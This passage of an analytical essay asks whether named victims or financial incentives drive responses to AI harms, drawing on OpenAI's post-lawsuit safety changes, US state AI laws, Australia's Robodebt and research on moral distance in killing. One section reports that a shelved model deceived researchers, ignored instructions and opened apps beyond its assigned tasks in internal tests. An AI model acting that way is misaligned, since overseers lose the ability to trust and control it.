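Even legislators who react to stories as citizens do must work through parties, committees and lobbyists. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills in those years, often with support from both parties.

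Jacobson and colleagues attribute this cooperation to the newness of AI. Neither party had a fixed position on it, and supporters of a bill could choose which existing debate to attach it to. A rule about algorithms in insurance pricing, for instance, might avoid the party quarrels that the same rule would provoke in criminal justice. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and bills moved from study groups to binding rules. This explanation does not refer to how near the harms felt, and cooperation could decline without legislators feeling more distant from the victims. A bill on the symptom checker could fail in the same way even if every committee member had met Halloran.

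### A lawsuit, a product change and a count

There are far fewer leaders of major AI labs than legislators, and these lab leaders have little reason to let psychologists test them. Some of their companies' conduct is public, but it is harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody varied one factor at a time.

In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the company then announced changes to how it handles suicidal users. On 2 September it published a plan for the next 120 days. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the plan included stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services and the use of a more careful model when a user showed signs of acute distress. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced a retrained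 default model and estimated how many users were at risk.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the number of weekly users at roughly 800 million, which gives

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

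OpenAI described conversations that raise such safety concerns as "extremely rare". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number of people in the headline, which makes the same data sound very different.

The 1.2 million people appeared to be in danger, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million will include many who are thinking about suicide, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. The estimate is also rough, because a system that searches for something so rare will flag many people by mistake. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, since the same person may appear in many weeks.

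The estimate of 1.2 million also does not measure how often ChatGPT responded badly. In a test built from difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model met OpenAI's standards 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so multiplying 1.2 million by the remaining 9 per cent would not give the number of bad answers. The company estimates that unsatisfactory answers in real conversations on these subjects fell by 65 per cent.

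The order of events fits the idea that one identified victim prompted the company to act when a rate had not, but the date the company published its estimate doesn't show when it first had one. OpenAI says that it already had safeguards against suicide and self-harm, and that it usually measures a problem before fixing it. Its managers may have seen an early version of the estimate before the lawsuit, or they may have ordered the estimate because of the lawsuit.

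Besides presenting a victim, the lawsuit brought the risk of damages and weeks of bad publicity for a company trying to win paying customers. OpenAI's managers would have had good reasons to act quickly even if they felt nothing for Raine. Whatever their motive, the changes went beyond cases like his. OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its routine safety tests for new models, even though the harm from such reliance is diffuse.

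### A release shelved without a victim

A year later, OpenAI held back a model that the public had never used and that had therefore harmed no member of the public. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's safety standard. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they gave it.

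Test results changed an expensive decision, even though anyone the model might have harmed was at most a statistical victim. This is enough to reject the strongest form of the fourth premise, that harms without identifiable victims cannot influence the people in charge.

OpenAI's caution does not show that its leaders give such victims their full weight. A model that ignores instructions and opens applications without permission is also a bad product, and the first people to suffer would be paying customers. Caution was also easier at that time because OpenAI already had new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

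### Incentives that look like distance

Suppose the company behind the symptom checker could remove the fatal fault by withdrawing the tool for three months. That would prevent about 50 deaths, worth $290 million at the Environmental Protection Agency's old figure of $5.8 million per life. Meanwhile a rival would take customers worth $40 million. Families can trace only one death in 50 to the tool, and each case costs the company $10 million, so leaving the tool on the market adds one expected lawsuit. All these figures except the agency's are invented. The company saves

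$40 million − $10 million = $30 million

by doing nothing. The sum would be the same if the 50 people lived on the managers' own street and were going to die next week.

If families could trace one death in ten, the company would expect five lawsuits costing $50 million, and withdrawing the tool would save it money, even if nobody's feelings had changed. Diffuse harm costs the company little because it is hard to prove. A company that cares only about profit will therefore neglect statistical victims and respond to identified ones, just as it would if its managers were subject to the identifiable victim effect. The large retests of that effect found little or nothing, which is a reason to consider financial incentives first.

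Competition can hold back managers who do care. If the rival's tool has the same fault and a law makes both companies withdraw their tools at the same time, neither loses customers to the other, which removes the main drawback of the repair. These managers might refuse to act alone but still welcome the law.

Responsibility may also be so divided that nobody feels responsible. At the symptom checker's company, one team might estimate the error rate, another set the release date and a third check the legal risk. Each could do its job well and assume that someone else had decided 200 deaths were acceptable.

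Motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion, would affect what managers believe about the deaths in the first place. An audit that estimates 200 deaths rests on old cases and assumptions, and a manager who wants to keep the tool on sale can always find one to doubt. Politicians appear to reason this way. The Living Library's *The Role of Evidence in Politics* describes experiments that Martin Baekgaard and colleagues ran with 954 Danish politicians. According to a summary by PoliSciData, extra information strengthened the influence of prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite. If laboratory leaders are similar, a longer safety report may not persuade one who has already promised investors a release.

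### Telling the explanations apart

If a company ignores 200 statistical deaths but rushes to help one named victim, Halloran, the identifiable victim effect and the profit motive could each explain its behavior. Cases in which only the company's incentives changed, or only whether a victim was identified, would better separate the two explanations.

A regulator could fine the company for every death an independent auditor estimates, whether or not the victim is named. If the company then repaired the fault within weeks, its earlier neglect was probably about money, since the victims would be no more identifiable than before. In the opposite case, managers read the file of a patient abroad whose family cannot sue and whose story never reaches the press. If they then changed the product, after ignoring the same risk when it was presented as a percentage, the patient must have mattered to them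 apart from any threat of a lawsuit.

If competition affects release decisions, it should show in their timing. A company is responding to the market if it holds models back only when it has just released another or when no rival is close. To test for divided responsibility, a company could make one executive sign a statement accepting responsibility for the expected deaths before each release and see whether its decisions changed, although they might also change because signing exposed the executive to legal risk.

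Psychological distance and motivated reasoning would lead to different responses to AI's benefits. If leaders neglect harms in the 2040s because that decade feels remote, they should give equally little weight to the cures AI might bring then. Leaders who are looking for reasons to release a model will find the cures credible and the harms speculative.

The most direct test would be an experiment inside the companies. Before a release decision, every reviewer would receive the same estimate of harm, and a random half would also read about one person who had already suffered that harm. A single company would probably have too few reviewers to detect a modest difference, so several companies would need to pool their results over many decisions. Researchers would also need the test results for the models the companies released. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether a shelved model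 such as GPT-6.1 Astra is typical of how a laboratory treats bad results or a rare exception.

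## Named victims and unnamed harms in AI law-making

Law-making leaves a fuller public record than decisions inside a company. In 2025 and 2026 several American states passed laws about AI harms. Some of the debates centred on teenagers who had died, and others on disasters that had not happened. In an older case, an Australian government kept using an automated system for years after the press reported a death linked to it.

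The table sorts four episodes by whether identified victims were prominent in the debate and whether the authorities responded within about two years.

| | Response within about two years | Slower or weaker response |
|---|---|---|
| Identified victims prominent | California's laws on companion chatbots | Robodebt, an automated debt scheme in Australia |
| No prominent identified victim | Laws on the most powerful AI models in California, New York and Illinois | Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination |

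Someone could have been found for the bottom row too. Derek Mobley, for example, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him when he applied for jobs, but he never became the face of Colorado's law.

### Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and the chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. She said he had developed an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with one of the chatbots, according to AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. The developers argued that free-speech rights protected what their chatbots wrote, but a federal judge let the case go ahead, according to *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* in the campaign newsletter Tech Oversight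 Project.

Two California state senators, Steve Padilla and Josh Becker, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. The bill dealt with companion chatbots, AI systems that can maintain a relationship with a user over many conversations, and Garcia campaigned for it alongside Padilla. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died that April, too late to have prompted the bill, though his death may have helped it pass. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

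Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that SB 243 attracted more attention after Raine's death. But it also mentions a scandal with no named victim, over internal Meta documents that reportedly described chatbots having "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes him referring to "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech". The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Companies must also tell children that they are talking to an AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

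The Raines had wanted a different law. Wolffe reports in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that they and other parents had spent weeks urging Newsom to sign AB 1064, which would have kept companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. An industry association warned that the bill would give companies a strong reason to stop offering chatbots to minors. Newsom vetoed it, so even a prominent victim's family did not get the law they asked for, at least not that year. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and two other organisations had withdrawn their support from SB 243, which critics said legislators had watered down after hearing from industry.

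Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026. Common Sense Media and OpenAI first proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the new bill was meant to build on that proposal. OpenAI, which the Raines were suing, therefore helped to shape the law named after their son.

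SB 1119, or Adam's Law, passed the California Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) lists the law's main requirements. Companies must assess the risks to children, give parents controls, and have a plan for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a chatbot for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. Independent auditors will check whether companies comply.

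Legislators had statistics as well as stories. The Assembly committee's analysis described eight cases, including Raine's, in which people alleged that a chatbot had contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. It also reported that about half of teenagers had used companion chatbots and that, according to OpenAI's data, some 560,000 users a week might be showing signs of psychosis or mania. The record does not show which of these changed anyone's vote.

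Although Adam's Law is named after one boy, much of it protects statistical victims. Its risk assessments have to estimate how likely a chatbot is to harm children, and its audits can find faults before any family has a reason to sue.

### Robodebt after the first reported death

The Australian government started Robodebt in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Software compared the income people had declared with their tax records, and the government asked them to explain any discrepancy. If they did not, the system usually spread their earnings evenly over the period their employer said they had worked.

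Suppose a student earns A$1,800 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. If her employer's record gives only the total for the whole year, the system assumes that in every fortnight she earned

(13 × A$1,800) / 26 = A$900.

She truthfully declared no income in the second half, but the system treats her as having hidden A$900 a fortnight and bills her for benefits she was entitled to.

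By law, entitlement depended on what people actually earned each fortnight. Greggery (2023), a barrister who assisted the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, says in the lecture *Justice for Robodebt* that government lawyers had pointed this out in 2014. The scheme went ahead without the legal change that officials had been told it needed. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

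Rhys Cauzzo, a 28-year-old with severe depression and anxiety, died by suicide in January 2017 while the government was pursuing him for debts. Newspapers reported his death, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. AAP reports that senior officials tried to distance the department from the death, which the Royal Commission considered typical of their efforts to control the story. The minister, Alan Tudge, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled her son's case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively".

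Being identified could even make victims easier to attack. When welfare recipients complained to the media, Tudge's office used details of their cases to rebut them. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, said this made clear to anyone thinking of publicly criticising the agency that "they were taking a risk", according to another article in The New Daily (2023). Her report called the tactic an abuse of power, as quoted on the blog North Coast Voices.

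Other warnings failed too. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and in January 2017 a department lawyer advised that the law did not permit averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry that month. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the preface to Holmes's report, where she found it disheartening that neither the Ombudsman nor the tribunal that hears welfare appeals had hindered the scheme.

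It took lawsuits to stop the government from raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2019 a university student challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and a second woman, Deanna Amato, followed. The first case led the government's solicitors to review averaging, and that March they advised that it was probably unlawful. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion. On 19 November the government announced that it would end the practice. Eight days later it agreed to a court order in Amato's case declaring that such calculations could not establish a debt, according to a Senate report quoted by Barnold Law (2022).

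So the government stopped the scheme shortly before it formally lost in court, because it expected to lose. The Royal Commission credited the department's top official, Renée Leon, rather than then-minister Stuart Robert, with acting first to end the scheme, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

Amato was also an identified victim, but her case did not depend on sympathy. A court needs a particular person with a claim, and once it had one, the question was whether the calculation was legal. Her case suggests that identifying a victim can also matter because it makes a lawsuit possible, an effect the charity experiments could not detect.

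It is harder to say why Cauzzo's death did not have the same effect. The government wanted to save money, and Scott Morrison, the minister who brought the scheme to cabinet, had spoken of cracking down on welfare cheats. Voters who believed that recipients were dishonest may have blamed them for their debts, much as some state legislators who read about Jason doubted that a supermarket would help him.

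### Laws against disasters that have not happened

In February 2024, the month Setzer died, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report dangerous incidents. The experts argued partly from history, including the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

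The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, also relied on expert warnings. Neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported their bill, and the sponsors pointed out that leading companies had already promised many of the same precautions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois could draw on both laws when it passed SB 315, which was signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

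No named victim like Setzer or Raine prompted any of these laws, yet California took about as long to legislate on catastrophic risk as on chatbots. SB 53, on catastrophic risk, became law about 20 months after Wiener introduced its predecessor, and SB 243, on chatbots, about 20 months after Setzer's death. Newsom signed the two laws two weeks apart and vetoed a stronger bill on each subject.

Diffuse harms may not lead to laws as easily as a possible catastrophe does. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ordinary fault in the invented symptom checker kills people one at a time, so it would not meet this definition even if the checker ran on one of the most powerful models. The flaw that might kill 200,000 users at once could meet it. Legislators acted on an improbable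 disaster without waiting for a victim, but their definition leaves out harm spread over many separate cases.

These laws were also relatively easy to accept because they apply to a small number of very large companies, some of which already published safety frameworks. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. A law imposing new duties on thousands of employers would have met more resistance, no matter who the victims of the harm were.

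### Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad act against algorithmic discrimination, which happens when software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. The act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care, and it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers had acted quickly against a diffuse harm, but the act ran into trouble before companies had to comply with it.

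Colorado's AI rules were due to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis put them on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to deal with the budget. The session drew four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that leading Democrats thought they had reached a compromise on Sunday night, but by Monday it was falling apart, mainly over how far AI developers and the companies using their products should be liable for discrimination. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had tried to broker the deal, blamed the technology industry. Legislators instead delayed the rules to 30 June 2026.

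Business Law Today argued that this was no victory for large technology companies, because the act was still standing. Nine months later, it was replaced without ever having taken effect. Scace (2026) notes in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The final Senate vote was 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

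The replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), it drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirement to assess a system's impact. Companies must instead tell people when software influences an important decision. After an unfavourable decision, they must describe the software's role within 30 days. People can then correct mistakes in their data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

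These rights may do little against a statistical harm. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 30 per cent of qualified women and 25 per cent of equally qualified men. If 10,000 qualified women apply, the difference costs about

10,000 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 500

of them a chance at a job, but nobody can tell which 500 of the 3,000 rejected women they are. Any one of the 3,000 can request an explanation and a second look at her application. Neither would necessarily reveal the difference in rejection rates, which an impact assessment might have found. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to discover the pattern before anyone can use them.

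Even this lighter version faces calls for delay. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in October that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general had so far offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". With a twelve-month extension, the first duties would begin more than three years after Colorado passed its original act.

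### One legislature, two AI bills

The four cases differ in so many ways that comparing them shows little about the effect of identifying victims. Colorado offers a closer comparison because the same legislature that replaced the discrimination act in May 2026 also passed a law on chatbots. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the chatbot law requires companies to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for suicidal users.

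The chatbot bill had an identified victim, Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. When state senator Kyle Mullica invoked her death during the debate, her mother, Cynthia Montoya, was opposing the bill as too weak. The Miami Herald reports that she objected because the bill required some protections only where "technically feasible", which she thought would let companies decide for themselves. One of the bill's sponsors told KSJD (2026) that the sponsors had worked with technology companies on rules the companies could reasonably implement.

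In one month, legislators added protections for chatbot users and removed some for people denied jobs and loans by software. This fits the idea that identified victims influence legislators, but the chatbot bill may instead have passed because fewer businesses had reason to fight it. The chatbot law places duties on the companies that run chatbots, while the discrimination act would have affected employers, banks and hospitals across the state.

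Similar bargaining has happened elsewhere. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* gives the example of an Arizona bill whose protections for children applied only to account holders, so a child using a chatbot without an account might have none. A company that expects public anger to produce some law has good reason to influence its wording instead of opposing it outright. A victim may therefore have more effect on whether a law passes than on what it contains.

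### Children, lawsuits and organised parents

The victims in the chatbot debates were mostly children, whom few people would blame for what happened. Robodebt's victims were mostly adults whom the government had accused of taking money they were not owed. If legislators responded to Raine and ministers did not respond to Cauzzo, the reason may be that people sympathise more readily with children than with supposed welfare cheats. Both victims had names and grieving families, so identification cannot explain the difference.

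Lawsuits are another possible cause. The Raines' suit put their son's conversations with ChatGPT on the public record, and the Assembly committee reproduced part of the last conversation in its analysis of SB 1119. Those records could still have shown legislators how the product had behaved without a name or a photograph attached. In Australia, litigation ended a scheme that had continued despite press reports of a death.

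Parents also did political work that most victims' families cannot. Garcia and the Raines gave interviews, campaigned for particular bills and kept raising the issue. But organised parents do not always succeed. In November 2025, the mothers of Cauzzo and of Jarrad Madgwick, another young man who died after receiving a Robodebt notice, took a petition with more than 15,000 signatures to Parliament. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt families call for end to protection racket* (2025) claims that no minister or official had yet been held accountable.

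SB 53 shows that a law can pass without an identified victim, and Robodebt shows that a government may not act promptly even when there is one. Identification could still matter a great deal, just as smoking matters for lung cancer though it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose an identified victim doubles the chance of a prompt law from 30 to 60 per cent. Of 100 harms with identified victims, 40 would still get no prompt law, and of 100 without them, 30 would get one. Examples for every cell of the table would be easy to find, and they would be just as easy to find if identification had no effect.

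Measuring the effect would require a set of bills not chosen for their outcomes. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots, so researchers could record which ones were linked to a local victim, how far each bill got and how much weaker it became. They would need to account for state size, since larger states will have more victims and more lobbyists. Comparing each chatbot bill with other AI bills in the same legislature would help, as it does in Colorado, but the bills would still differ in whom they regulated.

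### Moral panic and badly aimed rules

A prominent victim might lead legislators to pass a bad law quickly. Ambrose (2026) makes this case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. Ambrose argues that legislators reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and that they are now copying ineffective rules from social media. Conflicting state laws could make compliance harder without making children safer, and broad restrictions could cut children off from useful tools.

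Adam's Law partly meets this standard. Ambrose favours parental controls and measures to deal with conversations about suicide, and the law has both. It also determines users' ages from a signal sent by their devices, similar to the "child flag" Ambrose recommends. But Ambrose advises against mandating time limits, banning targeted advertising or making a scapegoat of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Adam's Law limits children's time and restricts advertising aimed at them, and companies can be liable if they do not take reasonable measures against excessive flattery.

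Ambrose says that recent child suicides and violent shootings establish "a clear need" for effective rules. The disagreement is about which rules would work, and a death can draw attention to a fault without showing how to fix it. Time limits, for instance, are supported by more than a general fear of screens. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is a reason to expect shorter ones to be safer. But this does not show that one hour is the right limit, or that a child in distress would be better off when the chatbot stops answering.

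Adam's Law leaves out adults, which is better evidence that it is poorly aimed. The committee's list of cases includes a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT, but the law's time limits and parental controls would not have applied to him. OpenAI's estimate of how many users might be suicidal was not limited to children either. Adults in California are covered by the crisis procedures that SB 243 requires for users of any age. From July 2027, companies must also report every year on how they handle conversations about suicide, including how often they refer users to crisis services. Those figures will include people who are never named in the news, though a count of referrals will not show how many of them got help.

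## Distance from those killed by remote and autonomous weapons

The invented symptom checker causes deaths by accident, and nobody at a chatbot company wants a user to die, but people use weapons to kill on purpose. The worry about distance here is instead that people far from their victims may kill too readily, because they feel less of what they are doing. Philosophers use the term "moral distance" for a separation between an agent and the person harmed that weakens the agent's sense of doing harm or of being responsible for it.

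*Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) begins with Hiroshima. The crew of the bomber saw a flash and a mushroom cloud and felt the shockwave, but did not see the suffering of the roughly 70,000 people the bomb killed. William Parsons, who armed the bomb, recalled feeling "no particular emotion" about what was coming. But distance evidently does not determine how people feel about those they help to kill. Claude Eatherly, a pilot with a relatively minor role in the bombing, suffered immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient, according to *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz).

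### Physical, perceptual and causal distance

"Distance" can mean at least three things here. Physical distance is the space between the killer and the victim. Perceptual distance grows as the killer sees and hears less of the victim. Causal distance grows with the number of people and machines between a decision and a death.

| | Physical | Perceptual | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper | Medium, often several hundred metres | Small, because the scope shows the victim's face | Small, because the sniper pulls the trigger |
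| Drone crew | Very large, often thousands of kilometres | Small or medium, because the crew may watch the victim for hours or days | Medium, because the crew fires but others may choose or approve the target |
| Officer approving a machine's target list | Varies | Large, because the officer may see only a name and some data | Large, because software picks the target and someone else attacks it |

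An officer working from a list of targets may be an hour's drive from the people on it and still know less about them than a drone crew on another continent knows about its target. If distance makes killing easier, it matters which kind of distance has that effect. A better camera reduces perceptual distance without changing physical distance, and an autonomous weapon increases causal distance even if its target is only a mile away.

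### Milgram's learner in the next room

The classic evidence that closeness restrains people comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram ran four versions with 40 men in each, and moved the learner closer to the participant in each successive version.

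| Position of the learner | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 62.5% |
| In the same room, close to the participant | 40% |
| In the same room, with the participant forcing his hand onto a metal plate | 30% |

Obedience fell by more than half between the first version and the last. This gap of 35 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 56 points. The second version fits the theory less well, because hearing a man cry out through the wall made almost no difference to obedience, but the data are also consistent with a drop of up to about 20 points.

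Milgram also varied causal distance. When an accomplice gave the shocks and the participant did a supporting task, 37 of the 40 participants continued to the end. In another version, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully, and some gave weaker shocks than they claimed. Distance from the person giving the orders made people less willing to do harm. A drone crew is far from its target but in constant contact with its superiors, and Milgram's results suggest that both conditions make obedience more likely.

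Moving the learner into the participant's room changed more than the distance between them. As Milgram pointed out, the learner could now watch the participant, who might have felt ashamed. The participant and the experimenter were also no longer alone together. Someone watching a target through a drone's camera can see the victim, but the victim cannot see them and is not in the room with them.

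Later critics have questioned what the experiments measured. The psychologist Gina Perry went through Milgram's archives and found that the experimenter had often gone beyond his script to press reluctant participants. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only 56 per cent of participants said they had fully believed that the learner was in pain. Perry also found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, which suggests that participants who believed the shocks were real tended to stop earlier. If doubt was more common when the learner was behind a wall, some of the obedience in those versions came from people who suspected that nobody was being hurt.

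Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam have argued that Milgram's participants carried on because they believed in the scientific project, not because they blindly obeyed orders. In 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy per cent of participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's version. Burger's study supports Milgram's general finding about obedience, but it did not test the effect of closeness because the learner stayed in the next room throughout.

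### Ladybugs and trapdoors

Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment by the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues. They wanted to study killing itself, and chose ladybugs because people tend to find them cute or lucky. An assistant showed 317 students a machine that seemed to grind up insects. Each student then received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and was told to kill at least two, with the option of killing them all.

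Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from a different room, where they could see and hear it over a video link. Half of the remote group believed the machine was elsewhere in the building, and half believed it was across the country. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.

Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than those who operated it remotely. Among the remote operators, those who were most of a continent farther away did not kill significantly more. Rutchick's team concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. That is consistent with the replication by Calderon and colleagues, who found that physical distance had almost no effect on abstract thinking.

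Unlike the other students, the remote students were out of the room, saw the machine on a screen, and did nothing that happened in front of them. The experiment does not show which of these differences made killing easier. Its results for students asked by a psychologist to kill ladybugs also may not apply to soldiers, who kill people under orders and for what they consider good reasons.

More recently, Federica Alfeo and colleagues varied people's distance from imaginary human victims. They used a computer version of the footbridge dilemma, in which a person can save five people from a runaway train by killing one. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that the 261 participants in the first study could push or shoot the victim, or open a trapdoor with a lever. They were less willing to kill when the method brought them closer to the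 victim.

Pushing and shooting differ in more than distance, so in a second study the action was always pulling the lever, and only the visible distance to the victim changed. The 46 participants again sacrificed a nearer victim less often, and they reported more guilt, shame and regret when the victim was close. This study isolates the effect of distance better, but it had few participants and no real lives were at stake.

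Distance mattered in the dilemmas, but extra distance did not matter for the ladybugs. These findings are consistent if distance matters only when it changes what people see. The trapdoor victim looked smaller or larger on the screen, whereas the students who thought the machine was across the country watched the same kind of video as those who thought it was down the hall.

The dilemmas also make it less clear that closeness leads people to behave better, since participants who spared the nearby victim let five other people die. Distance may make needless killing easier, but it may also help people compare how many would die under each option, as a commander choosing between two attacks ought to do.

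### What a camera shows

Whether a killer can see the victim depends on optics as well as miles. A person with good eyesight can make out details about 0.0003 times as large as the distance to them. With a lens, the smallest visible detail is therefore roughly

distance × 0.0003 / magnification.

The bomber over Hiroshima flew at about 9,500 metres, so its crew could not see anything smaller than about 3 metres across with the naked eye, including people. A sniper 800 metres away with a scope that magnifies ten times can see details of 2.4 centimetres, enough to make out a face. A drone camera that magnifies twenty times from 5,000 metres away would show details of 7.5 centimetres, enough to see that a man is carrying a child but not to recognise him.

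This calculation does not include the distance from the drone to its crew. The crew can work from another continent over a satellite link, and the target will look no smaller on their screen. Unlike a bomber, which passes over once, a drone can also circle for hours, so the crew may see the target eat with his family, then see the explosion and the people who come to collect the bodies.

Drone crews spend most of their time on surveillance, and Coeckelbergh argues from press interviews that they use what they see to imagine their targets' lives. This "empathic bridging" can lead them to see a target as a person again. It makes killing harder to live with, though Coeckelbergh concedes that it does not generally stop crews from doing it. Before making this argument, Coeckelbergh sets out the case that distance makes killing easy. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people are fully responsible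 only if they know what they are doing, and someone who cannot see a victim's body or face lacks part of that knowledge.

### Distress among drone crews

*A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* (Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Israel who knew drone work, including scholars, a therapist and military personnel. The interviewees thought that drone pilots do develop mental health problems because of their work. Few crew members should have such problems if operating a drone felt like playing a video game. The interviewees also thought that other soldiers are more likely to look down on these problems because the pilots were never on the battlefield, though this differed between countries and units.

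Eleven interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. In a 2014 study, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, and 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder, a lower rate than most estimates for troops returning from ground combat. In another Air Force study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of more than 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for factors such as age and past deployments, they found no significant difference in mental health problems.

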